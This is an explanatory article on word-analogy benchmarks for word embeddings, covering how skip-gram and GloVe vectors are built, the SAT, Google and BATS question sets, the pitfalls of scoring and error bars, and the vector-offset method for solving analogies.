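# Word-analogy tests for word embeddings: how they are built, run and checked, and what their scores show

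## Word vectors and four-term analogies

Word-analogy tests are a standard way to evaluate word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language-processing software uses to represent words. A typical question is "man is to woman as king is to what?" The tester subtracts the numbers for man from those for king, adds those for woman, and finds the word whose numbers are closest to the result. The answer is right if that word is queen. Since 2013 researchers have reported the percentage of right answers as a measure of how good a set of embeddings is. Many have also taken it as a sign that embeddings capture relations between words, such as male to female or country to capital, as well as which words are similar, but this interpretation is much more controversial.

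### How a word gets its vector

Embeddings are based on an observation linguists made in the 1950s, that words with similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word, but reads about ongchoi leaves and ongchoi sauteed with garlic or served over rice, will guess that it is a green vegetable, because spinach and chard appear in similar contexts. Software can use the same regularity over billions of words.

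One of the best-known ways of doing so is skip-gram, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced and which became part of the word2vec software. Each word in the vocabulary starts with two random vectors (a vector is just an ordered list of numbers, here perhaps 300 of them), one for the word as a target and one for the word as a neighbour of other targets. The program then moves through the text. At "tablespoon of apricot jam, a", with a window of two words on either side, the target apricot has four true neighbours: tablespoon, of, jam and a. For each of these the program also draws a few random words, say aardvark and Tolstoy, to serve as false neighbours. It multiplies the vectors for apricot and for a candidate neighbour number by number, adds up the products (the sum is the dot product), and turns the total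 into a probability with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Then it shifts the vectors a little so as to increase

log σ(jam · apricot) + log σ(−aardvark · apricot) + log σ(−Tolstoy · apricot),

a quantity that grows as the true neighbour becomes more probable and the false ones less so. At the end the prediction task has served its purpose, and the target vectors are the embeddings. Apricot and peach can end up close together without ever sharing a sentence, since much the same neighbours have pulled on both.

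The other method that recurs in this literature is GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014). It first counts how often each word occurs near each other word in the whole corpus. It then fits vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of their count.

Both methods give a word the same vector in every sentence, so "mouse" has one vector whether it means the rodent or the pointing device. Such embeddings are called static. Modern language models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, but the classic analogy test evaluates static embeddings.

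### Cosine similarity and offsets

Cosine similarity measures how alike two words are by comparing the directions of their vectors. It is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared components. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

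Jurafsky and Martin compute cosines between word vectors built from counts, without any training. In Wikipedia text, the words pie, data and computer occur near cherry 442, 8 and 2 times, near digital 5, 1683 and 1670 times, and near information 5, 3982 and 3325 times. Each triple is a vector. For digital and information, the dot product is 5×5 + 1683×3982 + 1670×3325, or about 12.25 million. The vectors' lengths are about 2371 and 5188, whose product is about 12.30 million, so the cosine, the ratio of the two products, is 0.996. For cherry and information it is 0.018. The vector for information is more than twice as long as the one for digital because information is more frequent in these contexts. Dividing by length removes that difference, whereas the dot product alone would favour frequent words.

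An offset is the difference between two word vectors, again taken number by number. The offset from man to woman is woman − man, which gives the direction and distance from the first word to the second. The analogy test depends on whether adding the same offset to a different word's vector gives a sensible result.

### Analogies and the ways of asking about them

A four-term analogy has the form a:b::c:d, which reads "a is to b as c is to d". Philosophers have studied such analogies since Aristotle, and examiners have long used them in tests. These tests come in three formats, and a score in one format is a poor guide to a score in another.

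In a completion question the tester supplies a, b and c, and the answer may be any word in the vocabulary. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) gives the example good:better::rough:?, where only *rougher* is correct. The vocabulary held 82,000 words, so a random guess would be right about once in 82,000 tries. A synonym of the expected word also counts as an error.

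A choice question gives a short list of possible answers. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, included analogy questions of this kind until 2005. For example, a student given the pair mason:stone had to pick the most analogous pair from teacher:chalk, carpenter:wood, soldier:gun, photograph:camera and book:word. The answer is carpenter:wood, since a mason works with stone as a carpenter works with wood. Turney and Littman used 374 such questions in *Corpus-based Learning of Analogies and Semantic Relations*. Random guessing gets 20% of them right, and the average college-bound student gets about 57%.

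In graded questions, the tester asks how well a pair of words fits a relation, instead of asking for a single right answer. The tester gives a typical pair, such as clothing:shirt, and the program scores other pairs, such as dish:bowl, by how well they fit the same relation. The tester then checks how well the resulting ranking agrees with one from human judges.

### Relational and attributional similarity

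An analogy is good when the relations in its two word pairs are similar, which is different from the words themselves being similar. Turney's *Similarity of Semantic Relations* defines the two kinds of similarity as different functions. Attributional similarity takes two words and returns a number, which is high when the things they name share many properties, as with dog and wolf. Relational similarity takes two pairs of words and is high when the words in both pairs are related in the same way, as with dog:bark and cat:meow.

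Two pairs of words can have similar relations even when the words themselves are not alike. In traffic:street::water:riverbed, traffic flows over a street as water flows over a riverbed, and the relations match closely enough that mathematical theories of traffic flow build on the comparison. Yet traffic is unlike water, and a street is only moderately like a riverbed, so this is a far analogy. In a near analogy, such as mason:stone::carpenter:wood, the words are also similar, because a mason resembles a carpenter and stone resembles wood. Someone could therefore solve the analogy by matching similar words, without considering what masons do with stone.

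Turney tested this shortcut on the 374 SAT questions. He scored each option by averaging two attributional similarities, a with c and b with d, and picked the highest. With the best of six measures of word similarity, he got 35% correct, compared with 20% for guessing and 47% for a method that compared relations. So the word pairs were similar enough for the shortcut to work in some of the questions, but not in most.

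This matters for embeddings because the usual completion questions are mostly of the near kind. In Athens:Greece::Oslo:Norway, one of the examples from 2013, the cities resemble each other and so do the countries. Cosine similarity between two word vectors measures attributional similarity, in a loose sense that includes mere association. Which words count as similar also depends on the size of the training window. Jurafsky and Martin report that with a window of two words on either side, the nearest neighbours of Hogwarts are other fictional schools, and with five they are Dumbledore, Malfoy and half-blood.

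### Animals in a parallelogram

The idea of solving analogies with geometry is forty years older than word2vec. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, built on a study by the psychologist Nancy Henley, who had asked people to rate the dissimilarity of each pair of 30 common mammals from 0 to 10. A scaling program then placed the animals in three dimensions so that the distances between them matched the ratings as closely as possible. The dimensions roughly corresponded to size, ferocity and humanness.

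Rumelhart and Abrahamson reasoned that "a is to b as c is to d" means that a differs from b in the same way and to the same degree as c differs from d. The offset from a to b in the space should therefore equal the offset from c to d, so the four points should form a parallelogram. For example, if son is at (0,0,0), daughter at (0,0,1) and uncle at (1,1,0), where the last number represents sex, then the offset from son to daughter is (0,0,1). Adding it to uncle gives (1,1,1), the expected position of aunt. There is seldom a word exactly at the ideal point calculated this way, so the model predicts that people will favour the option nearest to it.

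They tested this by giving 35 students 30 problems, each with four animals to rank. For rat:pig::goat:? the options were chimpanzee, cow, rabbit and sheep, and the published solution ranks cow first, then sheep, rabbit and chimpanzee. Across all the problems, students ranked the option nearest the ideal point first 70.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random choice, and the farthest option first less than 5% of the time.

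A second experiment tested the riskier prediction that choices depend only on the ideal point. The problems gorilla:deer::bear:? and beaver:sheep::dog:? have almost the same ideal point, so people given the same options should choose alike in both. Rumelhart and Abrahamson concluded that this held to a first approximation, but their summary statistic totaled 109.7, when chance variation alone would have produced about 60. Without the two worst comparisons, the total was still 84.0, compared with 54 expected by chance. The ideal point explains a great deal about the choices, but in some problems the particular animals in the question clearly mattered too.

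In a third experiment, students learned three invented animals only through analogies. They then rated how much these animals differed from the real ones, and their ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with the distances in the space. One of the three, the "bof", lay between elephant and camel, and several students described it as camel-sized.

Rumelhart and Abrahamson did not think their model covered analogy in general. It needs a set of concepts that all vary along the same few dimensions, as mammals do, and as colours do, for which they obtained similar results. It does not work for hierarchies, and they illustrated this by asking where the word "animal" itself would go in Henley's space. They thought the parallelogram described only one part of semantic memory, and they were already working on a network model that might cover more.

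### King, queen and a new benchmark

Henley's space had 30 words, and people had to rate every pair. Embeddings put tens of thousands of words into a space without any ratings, and in 2013 Mikolov and colleagues used them to revive the parallelogram method. They took vectors from a recurrent neural network trained only to predict the next word in broadcast news, and reported that "King - Man + Woman" gave a vector very close to Queen. (The sum is the same for man:king::woman:queen and man:woman::king:queen, because a parallelogram has two pairs of parallel sides.) They proposed that each relation has its own constant offset, so that apple minus apples is about the same as car minus cars or family minus families. On 8,000 completion questions about word forms, their best vectors got 39.6% right, while the best vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older technique that compresses tables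 of word counts, got 16.5%.

The skip-gram paper of the same year made analogies a routine way to measure the quality of word vectors. Mikolov and colleagues observed that researchers had until then mostly compared sets of vectors by printing a few words with their nearest neighbours and judging the lists by eye. They instead scored the vectors on nearly twenty thousand analogy questions with fixed answers. They also barred the three input words from being the answer, a rule that has remained part of the test.

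Further examples made the result famous. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) found that the word vector closest to Madrid − Spain + France was Paris, and stressed that they had given the model no explicit information during training about what a capital city is. A year later, Pennington and colleagues recommended the test because it examines the differences between word vectors as well as the distances, and presented GloVe's 75% score as evidence of meaningful structure in the space. When Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) retrained GloVe on recent text in *A New Pair of GloVes*, they still used the 2013 questions. Their 300-dimensional vectors from Wikipedia and newswire scored 71.8%, against 71.7% for the 2014 vectors.

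A correct answer, however, does not necessarily require the offset to be the same from pair to pair. If the offset from man to woman is short compared with the distances between unrelated words, adding it to king gives a point still close to king. Because the test excludes the input words, king cannot be the answer, and queen may be chosen simply because it is the nearest remaining word. This requires only that king and queen be alike, which is attributional similarity, and not that the offset between them resemble the one from man to woman.

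Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, review earlier findings that this problem arises in practice. The computed point often lies closest to one of the input words, and the expected answers tend to be predictable from the similarities among the words in the question. As early as 1993, psychologists had suggested that people might use a comparable shortcut, ranking the candidates by their similarity to c and ignoring the other words. Someone using it on rat:pig::goat:? might well answer sheep, or even cow, without considering rat or pig. A correct answer therefore may not show that the embedding stores the relation as a consistent offset, because something simpler could have produced it.

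## Choosing a question set and knowing how it was built

The choice of questions can change a score more than the choice of embedding does. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) trained GloVe vectors on about five billion words. The vectors got 80.4% right on the Google set, nearly twenty thousand questions released with skip-gram in 2013, but 28.5% on the researchers' own set. The new set covered other relations in other proportions, so readers need to know what is in each set to interpret its score.

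Researchers took the SAT and UNIT questions from tests for students. They built the SemEval set from the judgments of crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. They used programs to generate the Microsoft, Google and BATS questions from lists of word pairs.

### Questions written for students

Only part of Turney and Littman's 374-question set, which most researchers call the SAT set, comes from the exam itself. The collectors scanned 190 questions from a book of real SAT exams and took 14 from the website of the Educational Testing Service, which made the test. Another 90 come from unofficial preparation sites and 80 from guidebooks. The last two sources supply 45% of the set, and their questions may be easier or harder than the real ones.

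One question gives the pair word:language and the options paint:portrait, poetry:rhythm, note:music, tale:story and week:year. The official answer is note:music. But weeks are also parts of a year, so a program that has correctly recognised the part-whole relation still has at least two candidates. Ushio, Espinosa-Anke and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV*, describe this as a key challenge of the SAT questions for software. Several options can share the same broad relation, and the program has to find the closest match.

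The official answer is therefore the best of five choices, and pairs from other questions may fit just as well. Turney and Littman pooled the correct pairs from 369 questions and had their program rank the whole pool for each question. For barley:grain, the official answer is pine:tree, but the program ranked aluminum:metal and beagle:dog higher, and both are good answers. Turney and Littman thought aluminum:metal might be better than pine:tree, because barley and aluminum are both nouns without an ordinary plural. For tourniquet:bleeding, the program ranked antidote:poisoning above the official splint:movement, which wasn't in its top ten. Someone who turned the SAT questions into completion questions but kept the official answers would mark many sensible replies wrong.

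The usual human benchmark on this set, 57%, is an estimate. Turney and Littman worked it out from national statistics on the SAT's whole verbal section, which had 78 questions with five options each. In 2002 the average college-bound senior had a verbal score of 504 on the SAT's scale of 200 to 800, which corresponds to about 36 raw points. A student earned one raw point for a right answer and lost a quarter of a point for a wrong one, so that pure guessing would bring in nothing on average. If a student answers every question and gets a fraction p right, then

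78p − 78(1 − p)/4 = 36,

which gives p = 0.57.

The calculation assumes that the student skips nothing and that the 374 analogies are as hard as the rest of the verbal section, which also tested skills such as reading comprehension. Turney and Littman pointed out that the book from which they took the real exams suggests that analogies are somewhat harder than other verbal questions, in which case 57% is a little too high.

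People have also done much better than 57%. *SAT Analogy Questions (State of the art)*, a wiki page of results kept by the Association for Computational Linguistics, lists 81.5% for a 2013 experiment in which crowd workers voted on the answers. Voting cancels out many individual mistakes, so the 81.5% is a group's score, while the 57% is an average student's. A program scoring 65% would beat the average student but not the group, so anyone claiming "human-level" performance on the SAT set needs to specify which human score they mean.

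The set is also small, with 374 questions. The wiki page gives each score a 95% interval that treats the answers as independent, which is reasonable because each question has its own words. For Turney and Littman's program, which scored 47.1%, the interval runs from 42.2% to 52.5%, so a difference of two or three points between programs could easily be due to chance. The page also gives an interval for the 57% estimate, from 52.0% to 62.3%, but it is misleading because the main uncertainty is in the assumptions behind the estimate. Scores from different papers may also cover different questions. Ushio and colleagues, for example, set aside 37 questions for tuning and tested on the other 337.

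The UNIT sets consist of easier questions of the same form, from an educational website called English for Everyone. UNIT 2 has 252 questions for American schoolchildren in grades 4 to 12, from about age nine. UNIT 4, which Ushio and colleagues collected, has 480 questions in five levels from "high-beginning" to "high-advanced". According to the website, the fourth level matches the SAT and the fifth matches the GRE, the exam for admission to graduate school. A tester can use these levels to see whether a program fails where pupils would be expected to fail, but the publisher assigned them and they come with no measured pass rates. The questions have three, four or five options, so the chance of guessing one correctly is between 20% and 33%, and a tester has to work out the chance level for a set from its mix of questions.

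### Crowd judgments of better and worse examples

*SemEval-2012 Task 2* was designed to test how typical a word pair is of a relation, which choice and completion questions ignore. For example, an engine is a more typical part of a car than an antenna is. SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams run their programs on the same data. Jurgens, Mohammad and colleagues (2012) started from 79 relations that the psychologists Bejar, Chaffin and Embretson had listed in a 1991 book on how people solve analogies. The relations fall into ten families. Some are familiar, such as kinds of thing (flower:tulip) and cause and effect (joke:laughter). Others are finer than any in the other sets, such as the relation between an act and its unacceptable form (copy:plagiarize).

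The organisers collected the word pairs from crowd workers in two phases. In the first, each worker saw three sample pairs, such as flower:tulip, emotion:rage and poem:sonnet, and chose from a short list the description that fitted them. This showed whether the worker had understood the relation. The worker then wrote four more pairs of the same kind.

In the second phase, workers repeated the comprehension check and then looked at four of the collected pairs, such as weapon:spear, bird:swan, automobile:van and hair:brown. They picked the best and worst examples of the relation. Here hair:brown looks like the worst, since brown isn't a kind of hair in the way that a swan is a kind of bird. This method is efficient because the two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons between pairs.

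A pair's score is the percentage of judgments that named it the best minus the percentage that named it the worst. A pair that workers chose as the best in 9 of 20 judgments and as the worst in 3 scores 45 − 15 = 30. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a pair about which workers had no consistent opinion would score near zero. For the relation "an X is made from a collection of Y", bouquet:flower scored 51.7, army:soldiers 50.0, library:book 37.3, class:student 10.5, beach:sand −7.5 and garden:plot −32.8.

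These scores are relative. Beach:sand got a negative score, even though a beach does consist of sand, because workers compared it with pairs like bouquet:flower, where the collection has separate members. It would have scored higher in a list of poorer examples. So a tester can compare scores within a relation but not between relations, and a pair with a negative score isn't necessarily wrong.

Jurgens and colleagues also added 395 reversed pairs, an average of five per relation, bringing the total to 3,218. Reversing flower:tulip, for example, gives tulip:flower. Reversed pairs help identify programs that measure only how strongly two words are associated, because those programs score both orders the same, even though a flower is not a kind of tulip. In relations that work both ways, such as synonymy, a reversed pair may be as good an example as the original.

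The organisers compare a program's ranking of the pairs with the workers' by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match and around 0 when they are unrelated. They also check how often the program's scores would pick the same best and worst pairs as the workers did. Teams received the crowd ratings for ten relations in advance to develop their programs, and the test used the other 69.

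### Grammar questions from newspaper text

Mikolov and colleagues generated the Microsoft set, their 8,000 questions about word forms, almost entirely by program. They used software to label the parts of speech in 267 million words of newspaper text, then selected 100 of the most frequent words in each of four classes: comparative adjectives (*better*), plural nouns (*years*), possessive nouns (*city's*) and base forms of verbs (*see*). They matched each word at random with five others from its class and wrote each question in both directions, such as see:saw::return:? and saw:see::returned:?. Each grammatical relation therefore has 100 × 5 × 2 = 1,000 questions. There are eight relations: three between adjective forms, two between noun forms and three between verb forms.

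The set's advantages are that it uses common words, for which embeddings have plenty of training text, and has the same number of questions for every relation. But none of its questions test meaning, so a score on it is little evidence of whether vectors capture relations like country to capital. The possessive questions can also be impossible to answer, because software that prepares text for training often splits *city's* into *city* and *'s*. Vectors made from such text have no entry for the answer to a question like city:city's::bank:?.

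How a test handles questions with missing words can change scores noticeably. To compare their vectors with other people's, Mikolov and colleagues had to restrict the test to words that all the embeddings contained. This cut the questions from 8,000 to 6,632 and the vocabulary from 82,000 words to 36,000. Their smallest vectors scored 16.2% on the full test and 19.0% on the reduced one. The vectors were the same, but the reduced test left out questions about unshared words and had fewer wrong answers to choose from.

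Another policy is to count every question with a missing word as an error. *WordRep* (Gao, Bian and Liu, 2014) did this with a much enlarged version of the Google set, whereas the evaluation program that came with word2vec skips such questions. Skipping them favours embeddings with small vocabularies, because questions with rare words tend to be harder. Counting them as errors mixes up the quality of the vectors with the size of the vocabulary. A score should be reported with the number of questions it covers.

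### The Google set and the 573 pairs behind it

The questions in the Google set combine word pairs from lists written by hand. The lists contain only single words, so they leave out New York and many other places. Gao and colleagues counted the pairs in each of the 14 categories. The first five categories in the table are semantic, with 8,869 questions in total, and the other nine are syntactic, with 10,675. The last column shows how many points the overall score would rise if the score in that category alone rose by 10 points.

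| Category | Sample question and answer | Word pairs | Questions | Overall gain from 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | Athens:Greece::Oslo:Norway | 23 | 506 | 0.26 |
| All capitals | Astana:Kazakhstan::Harare:Zimbabwe | 116 | 4,524 | 2.31 |
| Currency | Angola:kwanza::Iran:rial | 30 | 866 | 0.44 |
| City and state | Chicago:Illinois::Stockton:California | 68 | 2,467 | 1.26 |
| Gender | brother:sister::grandson:granddaughter | 23 | 506 | 0.26 |
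| Adjective to adverb | apparent:apparently::rapid:rapidly | 32 | 992 | 0.51 |
| Opposite | possibly:impossibly::ethical:unethical | 29 | 812 | 0.42 |
| Comparative | great:greater::tough:tougher | 37 | 1,332 | 0.68 |
| Superlative | easy:easiest::lucky:luckiest | 34 | 1,122 | 0.57 |
| Present participle | think:thinking::read:reading | 33 | 1,056 | 0.54 |
| Nationality | Switzerland:Swiss::Cambodia:Cambodian | 41 | 1,599 | 0.82 |
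| Past tense | walking:walked::swimming:swam | 40 | 1,560 | 0.80 |
| Plural nouns | mouse:mice::dollar:dollars | 37 | 1,332 | 0.68 |
| Plural verbs | work:works::speak:speaks | 30 | 870 | 0.45 |
| Total | | 573 | 19,544 | 10.00 |

Of the 8,869 semantic questions, 94% are about capitals, currencies or American cities, and the other 506 are about gender. The geographic questions and the nationality questions, which count as syntactic, make up slightly more than half of the entire set. They all depend on the names of countries and cities, which appear often in news and encyclopedias. Vectors trained on novels or conversations could therefore do badly on these questions and still be good in most other ways.

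Ten of the set's categories fit Gladkova and colleagues' description of 20 to 70 pairs per category, combined in all possible ways. In the gender category, for example, each of the 23 pairs serves as a:b with each of the 22 others as c:d, which gives 23 × 22 = 506 questions. The currency and nationality categories lack a few combinations. City and state has 2,467 of the 4,556 possible questions, and all capitals has 4,524 of 13,340. Gao and colleagues could not tell how the set's makers had sampled the city questions, and the skip-gram paper mentions only that the makers picked pairs at random.

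### Independence and error bars

The questions in a category are far from independent because they reuse the same few pairs. If no calculation lands near the vector for *granddaughter*, for example, all 22 questions with that answer fail, and the gender score falls by 4.3 points. Grandson:granddaughter is also the a:b of 22 other questions, so one bad vector affects 44 of the 506 questions, or 8.7%. In general, if a category combines n pairs in every possible way, each pair takes part in a fraction 2/n of the questions. Reducing this dependence in the gender category would therefore require more pairs, not more combinations of the same ones.

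This makes the usual error bars too narrow. The standard error of a percentage based on N independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the proportion right, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. For a gender score of 80%, the interval is about 3.5 points either side if all 506 questions are independent, and about 16 points if the results depend entirely on the 23 pairs. The real uncertainty is somewhere in between, and it is closer to the wider interval the more often failures come from particular words rather than unlucky combinations. For an overall score of 75%, the corresponding figures are 0.6 points with N = 19,544 and 3.5 points with N = 573.

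A tester can get a better confidence interval by resampling the pairs instead of the questions. For the gender category, the tester draws 23 pairs at random, with repeats allowed, keeps the questions those pairs form with one another, and computes the score. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. A comparison between two embeddings is more reliable than either score alone, because both are tested on the same questions and a difficult pair usually lowers both scores. For a comparison, the tester should compute the difference between the two scores in each round and take the interval from those differences.

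Small differences between published scores can depend on very few words. Carlson and colleagues' retrained GloVe vectors scored 0.1 points higher than the originals, a difference of about 20 questions. In the all-capitals category, each country is the expected answer to 39 questions on average, so a better vector for one country could account for the whole difference.

### Forty balanced relations

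Gladkova and colleagues built the Bigger Analogy Test Set, or BATS, to correct the imbalance in the earlier sets. It has 2,000 word pairs, 50 for each of 40 relations, and the relations fall into four groups of ten. The inflection group pairs forms of the same word, such as student:students and strong:stronger. The derivation group pairs words with new words made from them, such as life:lifeless and create:recreate. The other two groups concern meaning. One covers relations that a dictionary or thesaurus would record, such as sofa:couch, car:engine and up:down, and the other covers facts about the world, such as fox:den, blood:red and Lincoln:president.

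The published size of the set is wrong. Gladkova and colleagues give 2,480 questions per relation and 99,200 in total, and ACL's *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)* repeats the total. But if each of the 50 pairs in a relation is combined with each of the other 49, there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 questions per relation and 98,000 in all. The error doesn't affect percentage scores, but anyone who counts the questions may find 1,200 fewer than the published total.

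Gladkova and colleagues chose the words in BATS more carefully than the makers of the Google set did. The Google set includes walk:walks as a verb pair, although both words are also nouns. A static embedding has one vector per word, so each vector also reflects the noun uses, which makes the verb relation less clear. For the grammatical half of BATS, Gladkova and colleagues excluded every word that the lexical database WordNet lists under more than one part of speech, then took the 50 most frequent remaining pairs in their corpus. In the semantic half, this rule would have removed common animals such as *dog* and *cat*, which WordNet also lists as verbs, and left mostly rare ones such as *aardvark*, which embeddings represent poorly. They therefore kept the common words and removed only the most clearly ambiguous ones. For example, they left the prophet Muhammad out of the famous people because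 so many others have the same name.

Unlike the Google set, BATS accepts more than one answer where several are right. If the relation is kind of animal and c is *dog*, both *mammal* and *canine* count, because WordNet gives both as broader terms for *dog*. Accepting alternatives makes the test fairer for relations of meaning, but a sensible answer missing from WordNet still counts as an error. Gladkova and colleagues also admit that their lists will contain some inconsistencies.

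The balance in BATS also reflects somewhat arbitrary choices by Gladkova and colleagues. Each relation counts for one fortieth of the overall score, so a 10-point improvement in any of them adds 0.25 points. But six of the ten inflection relations link forms of verbs (follow:follows, follow:following, following:followed and so on), so vectors that handle verbs well gain on all six. There is also no reason to think that a language contains inflection, word formation, dictionary relations and world knowledge in equal parts. The even split is still a good choice because it keeps one kind of relation from deciding the result.

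Researchers can also turn completion sets into multiple-choice questions. Ushio and colleagues did this with 550 items from the Google set and 1,998 from BATS to compare them with the exam questions. For each query, such as Paris:France, they offered the correct pair and three wrong ones: two random words from the first column (Rome:Oslo), two from the second column (Germany:Canada), and a pair from another relation in the same broad group (Argentina:peso). These questions are much easier than the SAT's. In this example, only the correct option is a city followed by a country, so a program could find it by matching kinds of word, without knowing which city is the capital of which country. A BATS score from four-option questions, where random guessing would score 25%, is not comparable with one from the original completion questions, where it would score almost nothing.

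### Overall and per-category averages

Researchers commonly summarize results on a question set with one of two averages. The overall average is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. The per-category average is the mean of the category scores, so each category counts equally. The two are identical in BATS, because its categories are the same size, but they can differ by more than ten points in the Google set.

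The differences come from the last column of the table of Google categories. If a new training method raises accuracy only in the all-capitals category, by 10 points, the overall score rises by 2.3 points, enough to look like real progress. A 10-point improvement in gender would add 0.26 points and probably go unnoticed. Either improvement would add 0.7 points to a per-category average.

Capitals are also an easy relation for embeddings, so their weight inflates the overall score. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, calculated both averages for several embeddings with the standard offset method. GloVe scored 79.6% overall but 67.8% per category, and skip-gram scored 75.1% and 66.6%. Vectors made by compressing a table of word counts to 1,000 dimensions scored 58.1% and 49.4%. GloVe therefore leads skip-gram by 4.5 points overall but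 by only 1.2 points per category, which is too small to mean much given the error bars above.

Both averages combine very different category scores. The standard deviation between categories, a measure of how far their scores typically lie from the mean, was 26 points for GloVe and 23 for skip-gram. Gladkova and colleagues found only one earlier study that had published results for each Google category separately, and its scores ranged from 10.5% to 99.4%. They also calculated that the two capital categories make up nearly 57% of the semantic questions, so capitals still largely determine the semantic score when, as is common, semantic and syntactic scores are given separately. The Microsoft set has the same problem to a lesser degree. Mikolov and colleagues' best result of 39.6% combined 62.2% on verbs with 29.2% on nouns and 23.9% on adjectives.

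Adding more word pairs can make the imbalance worse, because the number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of pairs. For WordRep, Gao and colleagues used new pairs from Wikipedia and a dictionary to expand most of the Google categories into 12 relations with 19,002 pairs and almost 70 million questions. Plural nouns, with 5,868 pairs, make up 49% of the questions. The five largest relations make up 99%, and the 8,010 gender questions about a hundredth of one percent. With CBOW, a relative of skip-gram that predicts a word from its neighbours, their 300-dimensional vectors scored 27.1% overall, while the mean of the 12 category scores is 22.9%. A gender score of zero would not have changed the overall score. The larger lists are still useful because they reduce the dependence on a few words, but only for someone who reports each relation separately or draws the same number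 of questions from each.

The per-category average is the better single number, but it depends on how the set's makers divided the questions into categories. The Google set has two categories for capitals, common capitals and all capitals, and nine of its 14 categories concern word forms. ACL's *Google analogy test set (State of the art)* warns that the usual averages may make embeddings look better than they are, and ACL's page on BATS suggests using analogies to describe an embedding rather than to grade it. In practice, this means publishing every category score with the number of pairs and questions behind it.

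The table below compares the sets as their makers published them.

| Set | Format | Relations | Size and options | Human data | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Choice | Mixed, not labelled | 374 questions, 5 options | 57% for the average college-bound student (estimated), 81.5% for a crowd vote | Small; 170 questions come from preparation sites and guidebooks |
| UNIT 2 | Choice | Mixed, not labelled | 252 questions, 3 to 5 options | Target school grades | Small; chance level varies by question |
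| UNIT 4 | Choice | Mixed, not labelled | 480 questions, 3 to 5 options | Publisher's five difficulty levels | Chance level varies by question; levels lack measured pass rates |
| SemEval-2012 Task 2 | Graded | 79 | 3,218 pairs to score | Crowd choices behind every score | Scores are comparable only within a relation |
| Microsoft | Completion | 8, all grammatical | 8,000 questions, whole vocabulary | None | Nothing about meaning; possessives are missing from many vocabularies |
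| Google | Completion | 14 | 19,544 questions from 573 pairs, whole vocabulary | None | Few pairs; half geography; capitals weigh heavily in the overall score |
| BATS | Completion, several answers allowed | 40 in four equal groups | 98,000 questions from 2,000 pairs, whole vocabulary | None | Incomplete answer lists; six relations between verb forms |

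## Computing an answer with vector offsets

The standard way to answer a completion question is to add and subtract word vectors, as in the king and queen example. This is called the offset method, or 3CosAdd, and it takes a few lines of code. Small choices in that code can change a score by ten points or more, and one of them makes some questions impossible to answer correctly.

### The four steps

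For a question a:b::c:?, the program first divides every vector in the vocabulary by its length, so that each has length 1. This is called normalisation. Next it computes

y = b − a + c,

the place where the fourth corner of the parallelogram should be. The program then takes the cosine between y and every word x in the vocabulary and ranks the words from highest to lowest. Finally it strikes a, b and c from the ranking and returns the top word that remains. This last step is the exclusion rule, which the skip-gram paper mentions only in a parenthesis.

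Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that the procedure has a simpler description. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is their cosine, so

cos(x, y) = [cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c)] / |y|,

where |y| is the length of y. That length is the same for every x and can't affect the ranking. The offset method therefore looks for a word that is similar to b and to c but not to a. It measures relational similarity by adding and subtracting three attributional similarities, and the offset's whole contribution to a word's score is the difference cos(x, b) − cos(x, a).

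### Man, woman, king and two candidates

Five words with invented vectors are enough to show each step. The vectors are man (1, 0, 0), woman (0.98, 0, 0.20), king (0.6, 0.8, 0), queen (0.5, 0.7, 0.51) and prince (0.5, 0.8, −0.33). The second number roughly stands for royalty and the third for being female. All five vectors already have length 1, apart from rounding.

For man:woman::king:?, the sum is

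y = (0.98, 0, 0.20) − (1, 0, 0) + (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.58, 0.80, 0.20),

which has length 1.008. The table gives each word's cosine with the three input words, the total that Levy and Goldberg's version produces, and the cosine with y, which is the total divided by 1.008.

| Word x | cos(x, woman) | cos(x, man) | cos(x, king) | Total | cos(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.59 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
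| queen | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| prince | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| woman | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| man | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Without the exclusion rule, which removes king from the list, the answer would be king instead of queen. The offset also affected the result. King's nearest neighbour is prince, at 0.94 against 0.86 for queen, so a program that ignored man and woman would have answered prince. The offset added 0.09 to queen's total and took 0.08 from prince's, which put queen ahead of prince.

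King remains the word nearest to y because man and woman are too close together. For vectors of length 1, the expected answer d is closer to y than c is only if the offset from a to b, measured along the line from c to d, is more than half as long as the offset from c to d. Here the offset from man to woman is 0.20 long and the one from king to queen is 0.53 long, so the first would be too short even if it pointed in exactly the right direction. Real word pairs are often as close together as man and woman are here. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) found that c was the word nearest to y for 93% of the Google questions with one set of skip-gram vectors.

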